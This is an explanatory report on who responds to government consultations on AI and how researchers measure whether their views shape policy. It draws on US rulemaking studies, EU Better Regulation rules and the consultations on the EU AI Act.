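# Who responds to government AI consultations and whose views end up in policy

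## What an AI consultation is and how influence is measured

Governments preparing a law, a plan or a set of guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask for outside views before they settle the text. In a formal consultation, an official body publishes a question, a draft or a finished proposal and invites anyone to reply by a deadline. Companies, trade associations, universities, campaign groups, research bodies and private individuals respond. The number of replies varies widely. Colombia's science ministry received 73 about its roadmap for ethical AI, while a US health department received 7,330 to its questions about AI in clinical care.

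Researchers who study consultations try to find out who replies and whose requests the government then meets. Finding out who replies is mostly a matter of counting, because many governments publish the replies with names attached and researchers can sort them into groups. Explaining why some groups organise to reply and others do not requires a separate theory. Influence is harder to measure. A final document seldom records which reply led to which sentence, and officials may have wanted the same thing before anyone wrote in. Respondents may also meet ministers, testify to legislatures and brief journalists, so a change that follows a written reply may not have resulted from it.

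### What governments must do with the replies

A consultation leaves the decision with the government. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, uses a five-step scale of public participation drawn up by a practitioners' association. At the second step, "consult", the government only seeks feedback on its analysis, options or decisions, whereas at the top step, "empower", it promises to carry out whatever the public decides. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, likewise warns people who comment on its own work that the process is not a vote and that the best policy may not be the most popular one (*Public Comment Policy*, 2024). Governments' obligations to respondents differ by country and, in the United States, by type of notice.

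US agencies have the strongest duty to consider public comments when they propose rules, the binding regulations they issue under powers from Congress. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule, accept written comments and consider them, but it does not mention replying to them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that the courts added the duty to reply. For decades, judges treated an agency's failure to answer an important comment as a sign that it had reasoned badly. Then, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described a procedural duty to "consider and respond to significant comments".

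A comment is usually considered "significant" if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. The boundary is blurry, and Levin describes two federal appeals courts that disagreed over whether the tax authorities had owed a land conservancy a fuller answer to the same comment. The number of comments raising a point matters little to this test. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not given a reasoned answer to one objection. According to the dissent, only one comment had raised that objection, and ambiguously at best.

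Several prominent US consultations on AI took a weaker form, the request for information (RFI), in which an agency gathers views without proposing a rule. Section 553 exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment. It also lets an agency skip the procedure for a binding rule if it finds good cause, an exception that the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) examines. An agency that issues an RFI largely sets its own terms. In its Federal Register notice on clinical AI (2025), the health department promised to consider every comment that arrived on time but said it could not respond to them individually. This is a loss for researchers, because an RFI need not produce the record that an agency creates when it has to answer significant comments, showing what it accepted and rejected and why.

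The European Union's treaties oblige the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, to consult the parties concerned. The Commission's own "Better Regulation" rules set out how. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) describes a "call for evidence", a document that outlines a planned initiative and, for the initiatives that need one, comes with a public questionnaire. A full public consultation has normally lasted twelve weeks. Afterwards the Commission publishes a synopsis. An opinion article on Euronews (2026) points out that, under the Commission's guidelines, stakeholders should learn how far their input counted and why certain suggestions did not.

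Practice has fallen short of this. In a 2020 report, summarised by the law firm Abreu Advogados, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, criticised the Commission for not explaining clearly how contributions influenced its proposals; around 40% of respondents were dissatisfied with what they heard about the outcome. In April 2026 the Commission revised the rules themselves in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a policy paper that stresses urgency and competitiveness. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the revision risks turning consultation from a treaty obligation into something the Commission may do at its discretion, and the campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) says it weakens the twelve-week standard. Both are critics with a stake in the argument. But in November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about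 EU institutions, had already found maladministration in the Commission's handling of urgent proposals. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, raised the subject with the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation* (2026).

The United Kingdom has no general statute on consultation. A duty to consult arises when a particular law imposes one, or when a public body has promised to consult or has always done so. Once a body consults, the courts hold it to four standards, called the Gunning principles after a 1985 case and endorsed by the Supreme Court in 2014. The body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their answers into account before it decides.

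These standards govern only the consultation procedure, so a respondent can win in court without changing the policy. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the British government had consulted unlawfully before it backed new nuclear power stations, partly because its consultation paper had contained too little information on costs and waste. The government consulted again and backed nuclear power again the following year.

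Some other countries have looser arrangements. Australian departments often publish a discussion paper and invite submissions on it, and Colombia's science ministry collected its replies through an online form.

### Sorting the respondents

Measuring whether a government listened to business more than to the public requires deciding who counts as business. Aaronson and Moreno sorted respondents by how they described themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments to US agencies, used six types: individuals, civil society organisations, trade associations and coalitions, businesses, universities and governments. It assigned organisations to these types with the help of US statistical agencies' codes for economic activity. Both methods are reasonable, but they may produce different shares of respondents in each group.

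Trade associations are the hardest respondents to classify. They are commonly non-profits, so a researcher who sorts by legal form may group them with charities and campaign groups, but one who sorts by interest will group them with industry because they speak for companies. This problem arises in a Harvard study of the comments on the 2025 US AI Action Plan.

Aaronson and Moreno's figures for one US consultation show how much such choices can change the shares calculated from the same replies. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency asked about AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It received 326 replies. Individuals sent 241 of them, companies 30, non-profit groups 17 and trade associations nine; most of the rest came from universities and think tanks. Companies and trade associations together sent 39 replies, or 12% of the total. If individuals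 are left out, as they might be in a study of organised interests, only 85 replies remain and the business share rises to 46%. If the trade associations are also counted as civil society instead of business, the business share drops to 35% and the civil society share rises from 20% to 31%.

The design of the form also affects how respondents are classified. Colombia's ministry asked people about their field of work, and Aaronson and Moreno's table lists one of the 73 respondents as an individual and 42 under academia. Some of those academics would presumably have counted as individuals if they had written to the US agency in their own names. Aaronson and Moreno found it hard to tell which Colombian replies came from a person and which from an organisation.

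Quality filters have a similar effect. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because comments that short rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments. They also removed mass-comment campaigns, in which one group organises many identical or nearly identical letters. Business was the largest group among the remaining 2,664 comments. This filtering was sensible for their purpose, which was to study evidence, but it makes the remaining comments a poor guide to who responded.

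When measuring influence, it makes sense to separate trade associations from civil society, and to use "civil society" only for non-profit groups that act for a cause or a section of the public. Even then, counting letters gives a trade association with hundreds of member firms the same weight as a lone consultant.

### Match, uptake and influence

Researchers who judge which group of respondents prevailed by comparing what each group wanted with the final document can confuse three different quantities. A *match* is agreement between what a group asked for and what the final document says, whatever caused it. *Uptake* is a change between the draft and the final document in the direction a respondent asked for. *Influence* is uptake that would not have happened without the respondent's effort.

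An invented example shows how much measures of influence can differ. Industry and civil society disagree on ten points of a planned AI law. The government publishes a draft that gives industry what it wants on six points and civil society on four. After both sides reply to the consultation, the final text gives industry what it wants on seven points and civil society on three.

The final text matches 70% of what industry asked for and 30% of what civil society asked for. But six of industry's seven matching points were already in the draft before anyone replied, so its match rose by only one point out of ten, from 60% to 70%. The 70% figure is accurate, but it is almost no use for judging what the consultation changed.

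Even the one-point change is a net figure, which different revisions could produce. The government may have changed one point and left the other nine alone. Or industry may have won three new points and lost two it had held, which also takes it from six to seven. In that case, the government changed five of the ten disputed points, and civil society had some success. Only a point-by-point comparison can distinguish these cases. The tally also counts the ten points equally, though one might decide whether the law covers a company at all and another might set the format of an annual report.

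The single point of uptake does not by itself show influence either. The government might have changed the text because of a court ruling, an election or pressure from another ministry. To show influence, a researcher needs some reason to believe that the text would have stayed the same if industry had not responded.

The six points in the draft remain unexplained. They may equally reflect the officials' own judgement or meetings held before the draft existed. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, in *Democratizing Rule Development*, argue that US agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposed rule, and are generally most open to alternatives then. If so, a study that starts with the draft may start too late. Low uptake during a consultation shows that the consultation changed little, but a group could still have had a great deal of influence earlier.

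### Tracing influence

Researchers infer influence from consultation replies in four main ways. The most common is to code positions. The researcher lists the disputed points, marks each reply as for, against or silent on each point, marks the final document in the same way and counts how often the two match. Language models now make some of this work possible for consultations that were once too large. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to label the topics in 4,322 replies to an EU consultation on online consumer protection. The model attached 15,368 labels and had to support each one with a passage copied word for word from the reply. In a check, 99.1% of the quotations matched the source.

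Checking that the quoted words exist does not show that the label fits them. A topic label also doesn't identify a position, since a games company and a parents' group can both write about age verification and want opposite things. Coding by hand has subtler weaknesses. Whoever lists the points to be coded decides which issues count as being in dispute. Respondents may also ask for more than they expect to get, or for things they know the government already intends to do, which gives them a high match score without any effort.

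Comparing the draft with the final text solves part of this problem, because it measures uptake rather than mere agreement. But it requires a draft, and an RFI often comes before one exists. It also misses the influence of a group that persuades the government to leave a favourable draft alone, because that group's uptake is zero. In the European Union, changes are harder to attribute to the consultation because the Parliament and the member states' governments amend the Commission's proposal afterwards, and lobbyists visit them as well.

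An official reply to a comment shows that somebody read it, but can be a misleading measure of its influence. Tran and colleagues describe work by the political scientist Alexander Love on 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that they were building a record that would stand up in court.

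A third method looks for reused wording. If a distinctive phrase from a company's letter turns up in the final text and was absent from the draft, the letter becomes a likely source. Software can search for such overlaps. One common measure, which Tran and colleagues used for the different purpose of finding duplicate comments, counts the characters that one would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. If that number is *d*, and the two texts are *a* and *b* characters long, then

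similarity = 1 − *d* / (*a* + *b*)

Identical texts score 1, and Tran and colleagues treated any pair above 0.90 as near-duplicates. The measure doesn't account for meaning, so "Providers shall report incidents" and "providers shall not report incidents", which differ by four characters out of 68, score 0.94. It also misses ideas that officials adopt but rewrite in their own words. Two texts may also share a phrase because it came from an earlier law or an international standard. Governments can make influence even harder to trace by reusing responses without attribution. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) required every respondent to state that the government could do this.

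The last method is to ask the officials, who alone know which options were considered and what changed their minds. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But they were describing what they valued in general, some time after the event, and they had a professional interest in having decided on the merits. Few officials will volunteer that a phone call from a large company decided the outcome. Interviews are more convincing when an official's memory of a change can be checked against dated drafts and meeting records that show when it was made.

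Even good evidence that the final text matches industry's wishes year after year does not prove regulatory capture, though many readers would call it that. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written on the subject with the historian David Moss, defines capture on ProMarket as a lasting pattern in which regulation departs from the public interest and serves the industry it is meant to control. A match is evidence that regulation serves the industry, but not that it departs from the public interest. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) says that several generations of research have shown that decisions correlate with industry's wishes, but few of these studies could show that the correlation was capture. The agency might be representing a legitimate interest or giving rational weight to some feature of the industry, or the industry and the public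 might want the same thing on that question. The conclusion to their book, on the Tobin Project site, says that simple correlations between interests and outcomes are no longer enough as evidence.

This standard is arguably too demanding. If only proof of a mechanism will do, an industry that works quietly may never be accused of capture. Carpenter responds partly by treating capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, and partly by looking for a usable measure of the public interest. He suggests the intent of the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means a drift away from the law's purpose. This measure suits an agency with decades of legislation behind it, but it is much less useful for AI, where governments have often consulted before any relevant statute existed.

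## Who commented and who was heard before AI

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation of why some groups answer consultations and others stay silent. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when acting together would leave all of them better off. Large groups whose members each have a small stake are the most likely to fail. Political scientists have since spent decades studying who writes to regulators and whether their letters influence decisions, mostly in the United States, where agencies publish the letters.

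### Olson's argument in numbers

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms €20 million each and benefit 100 million people by €2 each. The firms would lose €100 million and the public would gain €200 million, a net gain of €100 million. Anyone may write to the ministry about the rule. A thorough submission costs a firm €50,000 in staff time and legal fees, while a reply takes €50 worth of a citizen's time.

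For someone who cares only about the money, writing pays if

Δ*p* × *B* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the reply raises the chance of getting the desired outcome, *B* is what that outcome is worth to the writer and *C* is the cost of writing. For a firm, *B* is €20 million and *C* is €50,000. The submission therefore pays if it raises the chance of blocking the rule by more than 50,000 / 20,000,000, or 0.25 percentage points. For a citizen, *B* is €2 and *C* is €50. Even a reply that was certain to secure the rule would leave the citizen €48 worse off.

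The public could afford to respond. One cent from each of 100 million people would raise €1 million, enough for 20 submissions as thorough as a firm's. But people who didn't contribute would still benefit from the rule, so each person does best by letting the others pay. Collecting the cents would also cost more than it raised. The five firms have some of the same incentive to let others pay, because a submission from one protects the other four. But each has so much at stake that it would write one even if it expected no help, and five firms can easily agree to share the cost.

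Olson explained how large groups come to lobby. A trade union or professional association can offer services that only members receive, such as insurance, legal advice or a journal, and use members' fees to pay for its lobbying.

The theory still predicts less activity than governments see, and researchers have identified several exceptions. The simplest is that people write because they think it is right. If acting on a conviction is worth *D* to the writer, the condition becomes Δ*p* × *B* + *D* > *C*, and a citizen with almost no chance of changing the outcome will still write if *D* exceeds €50. A campaign group can lower that threshold by preparing a letter for people to sign. If the €50 stands for two hours of someone's time, the minute it takes to sign is worth about 42 cents. Self-interest alone would still not justify signing, because with €2 at stake the letter would have to raise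 the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, but people will sign if acting on their conviction is worth more than 42 cents to them.

Patrons are another exception. Foundations, rich individuals and governments fund groups whose beneficiaries would never pay for them. A foundation that valued the public's €200 million as its own would find a €50,000 submission worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by at least 0.025 percentage points, a tenth of the firm's threshold. The public's side of a consultation therefore depends heavily on what patrons care about.

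Political entrepreneurs can also take on the work of organising because they gain something from it, such as votes, readers or a reputation. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used "entrepreneurial politics" for cases where such a person rouses a scattered public against an industry that would pay for a proposed rule. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the usual example.

### Who wrote in

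Participation in US rulemaking fits Olson's theory fairly well if one counts organisations. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019), a research review, concludes that interest groups are the main participants in most rules and that business takes part at higher rates than others. To comment, a citizen has to know that an agency is drafting a rule, and then how and when to reply. Yackee also describes a study of financial rules in which fewer kinds of participant took part when rules were more technically complex.

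In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied the EPA's limits on toxic air emissions from more than 100 major industries. Industry sent about 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. These rules impose heavy costs on identifiable companies and spread the benefits over everyone who breathes the air, which is close to the case where Olson's theory predicts the widest gap. But Rossi and Stack (2023) describe a similar pattern across rulemaking generally, with many rules attracting no participation from citizens or public interest groups. They propose that agencies name in advance the stakeholders they expect to hear from and report afterwards whether those stakeholders took part.

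Counting letters gives almost the opposite picture. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure*, a chapter of a study of US rulemaking, that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80% of public comments, mostly as members of public interest coalitions. Mass-comment campaigns account for these numbers, and environmental groups run most of them at the EPA. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad lists the sponsors of 691 campaigns by type. Environmental groups sponsored 411 of these campaigns, and farming, energy and other industries sponsored 198.

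Comments from campaigns and organised interests also differ in length. Campaign comments averaged 223 words in Prasad's data. Holm and Goodwin (2025) used text mining to compare the arguments in comments and found that organised interests submit enormous documents, partly to build a record they can use in court. Citizens can therefore write the great majority of letters in a docket while only a few companies dispute the wording of a particular clause.

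### Whose requests agencies met

Early research found little evidence that businesses influenced rules more than other commenters did. In *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), the political scientist Marissa Martino Golden compared the comments on eleven rules from three federal agencies with the final texts. Businesses wrote most of the comments on many of the rules, but the agencies seldom made major changes for anyone, so she found little business influence. Tran and colleagues note that a 2002 study of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also found no disproportionate business influence.

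Yackee and Yackee (2006) challenged this conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?* They studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to see whether final rules had moved in the direction commenters wanted. Business commenters had an important influence on final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of comments rose. This correlation has more than one possible explanation. Officials may favour companies, companies may supply better information, or business may dominate the comments on the rules that nobody else cares to contest.

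Later work supports the last possibility, at least in part. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, reviews major US rules before they take effect. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analysed more than 1,500 rules at this stage. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. In a study of 36 transport rules, summarised in Yackee's review, business influenced some rules but did not dominate them overall. Comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent this by giving the agency other sources of information.

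Money matters within groups as well as between them. Waggoner and Yackee (2024), with Daniel Carpenter and others, identified over 6,000 organisations in more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more successful in changing the text. Wealth may have less effect on other rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, banks and other groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to change the Dodd-Frank rules, and few regulations attract that kind of effort.

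Mass-comment campaigns have a poor record of influencing policy. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper by political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues, compared more than 1,000 campaigns directed at the EPA between 2012 and 2016 with the agency's replies and the substance of its rules. The EPA acknowledged campaigns to a limited degree, but the researchers found no substantive response to them. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission received over a million comments on its plan to let media companies own more outlets in the same market. Mendelson (2012) reports that 99.9% of them opposed the plan and that the commission kept its position.

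But Congress soon lowered the commission's new limit on how much of the national audience one television company could reach, and in 2004 a federal appeals court sent much of the rest back to the agency. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found little evidence that pressure campaigns make lobbying more successful, and the study's *Conclusion* suggests that they most likely work indirectly, through members of Congress. Campaigns can also change how agencies explain their rules. When many commenters raised environmental justice (the unequal exposure of poor and minority communities to pollution), agencies were more likely to add a discussion of it to the explanatory text.

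Alexander Love studied 854 rules in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Counting citations will therefore overstate how much the cited groups achieve.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used a language model to extract 12,243 individual requirements, such as deadlines and emissions limits, from proposed EPA rules and match them with comments. They then compared the proposed and final versions. Requirements that five or more commenters had addressed were revised 69.0% of the time, against 51.5% for the rest. When they compared requirements within the same rule, the gap shrank enough that chance could explain it. The EPA revised 68.3% of the requirements that had at least one supporter and 62.3% of those that had at least one opponent, which suggests that officials were not deciding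 by counting comments for and against.

Fan and Yao found comments on only 684 requirements, or 5.6%, while the EPA revised about 6,300. So at least 5,600 revisions, roughly nine in ten, were to requirements that no identified comment mentioned. The true share is probably lower. Over half of all EPA comments consist only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered text from just a sample of those, so they probably missed many detailed submissions from companies. Their software may also have failed to link some comments to the requirements they discussed. Even after allowing generously for both problems, much of the text seems to change for reasons unrelated to the comments.

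### Information capture

Love argues that agencies answer powerful critics to protect themselves in court. Wendy Wagner, the legal scholar who led the study of toxic air rules, had already described how the same legal pressure could give those critics power over the agency. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), she used "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator by supplying it with large volumes of technically complex information.

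US law sets no general limit on how much a commenter may submit. A court may reject a rule if the agency overlooked a significant point, and a commenter who leaves a point out may be unable to raise it in court later. Well-funded participants therefore have good reason to send everything they have, in whatever technical detail suits them. Officials must work through all of it. Small groups cannot pay the engineers and lawyers needed to check it, and they eventually drop out. The agency then deals mainly with the companies that supplied the information, even if nobody was bribed and officials have no sympathy for industry.

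This theory is hard to test by measuring the length of comments, because a long submission may just reflect a complicated subject. The air-toxics figures are consistent with the theory, but Olson's would predict the same imbalance even without a flood of information. Better evidence would show public interest groups leaving a proceeding as technical material accumulated.

### Evidence from the European Union

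Studies of European Commission consultations also find that business interests participate the most, but their advantage in results is less consistent. *Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus* (2014), by Anne Rasmussen and Brendan Carroll, found that business interests dominated responses to the Commission's online consultations, though the size of their lead varied with the kind of policy. The Commission is also a patron in Olson's sense, because it gives grants to environmental and other civil society groups that might not otherwise be able to keep staff in Brussels.

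Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) measured the uptake of interest groups' views across 56 policy issues and about 2,700 groups. Software estimated each group's position from word frequencies in its consultation reply and placed the Commission's documents on the same scale. A group counted as successful if the Commission's text moved closer to the group's position between the early draft and the adopted proposal.

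Klüver found that a group's success depended on the whole coalition on its side of an issue, particularly on how much information, citizen support and economic power the members could offer together. Whether a group represented an industry or a cause made little difference by itself. A small consumer group could succeed because large companies wanted the same thing, and a rich company could fail because most other groups opposed it. This makes it harder to credit a particular respondent with a change. If the text moves in the direction ten groups wanted, all ten will appear successful, including any that the Commission ignored.

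Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, similarly found that US agencies are especially responsive to coalitions that represent a diverse range of organisations.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of rules. Yackee and Yackee's sample had about 50 comments per rule, whereas Fan and Yao's had nearly 2,000. A handful of companies may be the only ones paying attention to a rule that draws few comments, while officials working on a rule that draws thousands hear from many sides and can expect criticism whatever they do. Research on still larger decisions finds different winners. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that policy historians often credit significant changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although business lobbyists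 far outnumber them. This may be because historians are drawn to dramatic campaigns, but business could also plausibly win many small disputes and lose some of the famous ones.

Commenters' success also varies with what they ask for. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro, a public policy scholar, examined rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time. Requests for substantive changes succeeded much less often, and challenges to a rule's legal basis least often. Counting all requests equally therefore makes agencies look more responsive than counting only requests to alter a rule's main provisions, so Golden's finding that agencies rarely make major changes is compatible with Shapiro's 42%.

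Another difficulty is that proposed rules often change anyway. Leahey, who argues for studying individual commands instead of whole documents, reports his result in his title, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Fan and Yao, by contrast, classed about two-thirds of the requirements in their sample as unchanged or lightly edited. They say that Leahey's method, which compares the grammatical structure of sentences, cannot distinguish dropped requirements from rewritten ones. But when they checked their own classifications by hand, they found that many of the "light edits" altered what a company would have to do. Both methods suggest that revision is common, so a commenter who asks for some change to a clause has a fair chance of seeing one without having caused it.

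Most of these studies also start with a published proposal, so they tend to understate business influence by missing anything industry gained earlier, for example in its 84 contacts per rule on toxic emissions. Crediting business with changes that officials had already planned overstates its influence, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

### Predictions for AI

If these findings carry over to AI, we can expect companies and trade associations to respond to nearly every consultation, and to make up a larger share of respondents as the questions become more technical. Individuals would respond in large numbers only when an organisation mobilises them or a policy threatens something they already have, such as their income. Groups that speak for the wider public would respond wherever a patron funds them. This funding matters most for risks spread so widely that hardly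 anyone has a personal reason to write.

Olson's theory is less useful for predicting who will win, partly because AI also sets industries against one another. Companies that develop AI models, businesses that buy them and publishers whose work is used to train them may all have millions at stake in the same clause and want different things. Where they oppose one another, the US evidence gives no strong reason to expect the developers to win. Developers should have the best chance on obscure provisions that no other organised group contests.

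The lack of AI legislation could increase respondents' influence. In a study of 40 US rules and almost 1,500 comments, Yackee found that agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given clear instructions. Agencies consulting on AI have often had few instructions to follow. But such an agency can also ignore everybody, especially in an RFI, where it does not have to reply. Information capture should be weaker there too, since technical documents put less pressure on an agency that does not have to defend its response in court. Tran and colleagues found that in US consultations on AI, businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation, which does not fit a strategy of flooding officials with research.

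Requests to adjust a definition, a deadline or a reporting format will probably succeed more often than requests to change what a policy covers. Mass campaigns will probably have little direct effect on a policy's text, although they may persuade legislators to intervene later. A study that stops when the agency publishes its final document would miss that effect.

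## The European Union, 2020 to 2024: the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 was the first law to regulate AI across nearly every sector of an economy. It bans a few uses of AI, places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The European Commission drafted the Act. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amended the draft and had to agree on one text. The public could comment on the Commission's plans three times between February 2020 and August 2021. Most of the changes that campaigners and companies still argue about came later, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating.

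### Who replied

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for a future law. From 19 February to 14 June 2020, anyone could answer an online questionnaire about public support for AI, possible regulation, and safety and liability. The Commission had already been taking advice for two years. According to its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which gives the reasons for the proposed law, a group of 52 experts had written ethics guidelines and revised them after more than 500 submissions.

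The Commission's summary report on the white paper counted 1,215 replies. Citizens sent 406 and business sent 352, of which 222 came from companies and the rest from their associations. Another 160 came from campaign groups, consumer organisations and trade unions, 152 from academic institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. Business therefore sent 29% of all replies, or 44% of the 809 that came from organisations. (The Commission elsewhere gives a total of more than 1,250, probably because it includes position papers that arrived without a questionnaire.)

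In the same report, 42% of respondents wanted a new legal framework for AI, 33% thought existing laws might need changing and only 3% considered existing laws sufficient. The Commission proposed a new framework, which matched the most common response. But it would be hard to argue that the consultation caused this, because the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised legislation on AI before she took office in 2019.

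Fewer people took part once the plans became more specific. An outline of the planned law drew just over 130 comments later in 2020. The full proposal of April 2021 drew about 300 by the August deadline, a quarter of the white paper's total. The white paper's questionnaire was mostly boxes to tick, while anyone commenting on the proposal had to read a long legal text and write a response. Olson's theory predicts this drop when replying takes more effort.

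### What organisations wanted

The most systematic study of the white paper replies is *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), published in Business and Politics. The three political scientists began with 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, which left 505. If the Commission's count of 809 organisations is right, about 185 of them were among the unidentified senders. Removing them probably did not distort the balance between groups much, since business sent 40% of the replies in the sample.

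The study gave each respondent two scores between 1 and 5. The first averages the answers to six questions about how important the respondent considers the concerns that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate. The second averages the answers to six questions about how important it would be for a law to set requirements covering the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules.

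Tallberg and colleagues compared the groups using linear regression, which in the simplest version of their model amounts to comparing group averages.

| Group | Replies in sample | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, including trade associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
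| Others, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group in the study supported mandatory rules, and even businesses averaged more than 4, the score for "important". But businesses worried less and wanted laxer rules. They scored 0.47 points below academic institutions on concern and 0.36 below them on requirements, and both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the individual requirements, the gap was widest for human oversight (0.55) and narrowest for information about a system's purpose (0.23). The type of organisation explained less than a fifth of the variation in either score, so respondents within each group must have disagreed considerably.

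Technology companies were not clearly more hostile to regulation than other businesses. They seemed less worried, by about 0.4 points, though the evidence for that difference is weak. On mandatory requirements, they averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance.

The third finding is that business and everyone else disagreed more in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, which the study measured with an index from 0 to 10. In the regression, the gap in concern grows from about 0.3 points at the bottom of the index to about 0.9 at the top. The estimates for mandatory requirements look similar but are not statistically significant. Tallberg and colleagues nonetheless treat both results as support for their theory.

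The study measures what organisations said they wanted but does not compare their answers with the law, so it cannot show who influenced the law. The questions were also easy to agree with, because nobody yet knew which products the law would cover. A company could call human oversight "very important" and then lobby for a definition that excluded its own software. Respondents disagreed more openly in their written comments. A trade association for computer and communications companies warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a Brussels group that defends undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to check compliance, so that companies would not be regulating themselves.

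### Comparing the replies with the adopted Act

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared the white paper replies with the Act. Lake collected 440 position papers and kept the 326 that were in English and long enough to analyse. A program searched each sentence for keywords belonging to themes such as fundamental rights, competitiveness or certification. This produced a profile of how much attention each respondent paid to each theme.

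Lake then used a clustering algorithm to sort the profiles into six groups. The groups only partly followed the usual division between industry and campaigners. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the group most concerned with compliance costs and legal certainty, while NGOs made up 43.5% of the group most concerned with rights. The largest group wrote mostly about standards, certification and oversight, and contained companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities.

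Finally, Lake produced the same kind of profile for the white paper and for the Act, and compared them with the six groups using cosine similarity. If *u* and *v* are two profiles written as lists of numbers, then

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Suppose there are only two themes, and a law has nine sentences about oversight and one about innovation. A letter with eight sentences about oversight and two about innovation scores 0.99 against that law. A letter with three about oversight and seven about innovation scores 0.49.

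All six groups resembled the Act less than they did the white paper. The drop was smallest for the group that wrote about standards and oversight, larger for the rights group, and largest for the groups that stressed industry's needs and innovation. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering". A law has to set out who must do what and who will check, so requests for duties and procedures can survive the drafting, while hopes for an innovative or humane society tend to drop out, no matter who expresses them.

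This is a sensible hypothesis, but the method is too crude to test it because it measures vocabulary and ignores what people say about a subject. The letter that scores 0.99 in the example above could oppose every oversight clause in the law. One of the thesis's examples of a statement about competitiveness is a footnote that mentions the Catalan Competition Authority. More seriously, "regulation" is one of the keywords for the governance theme, which grew more than any other between the white paper and the Act. The Act is legally a Regulation and contains the phrase "this Regulation" throughout. Unless Lake's full set of rules excluded that phrase, some of the growth reflects the type of document.

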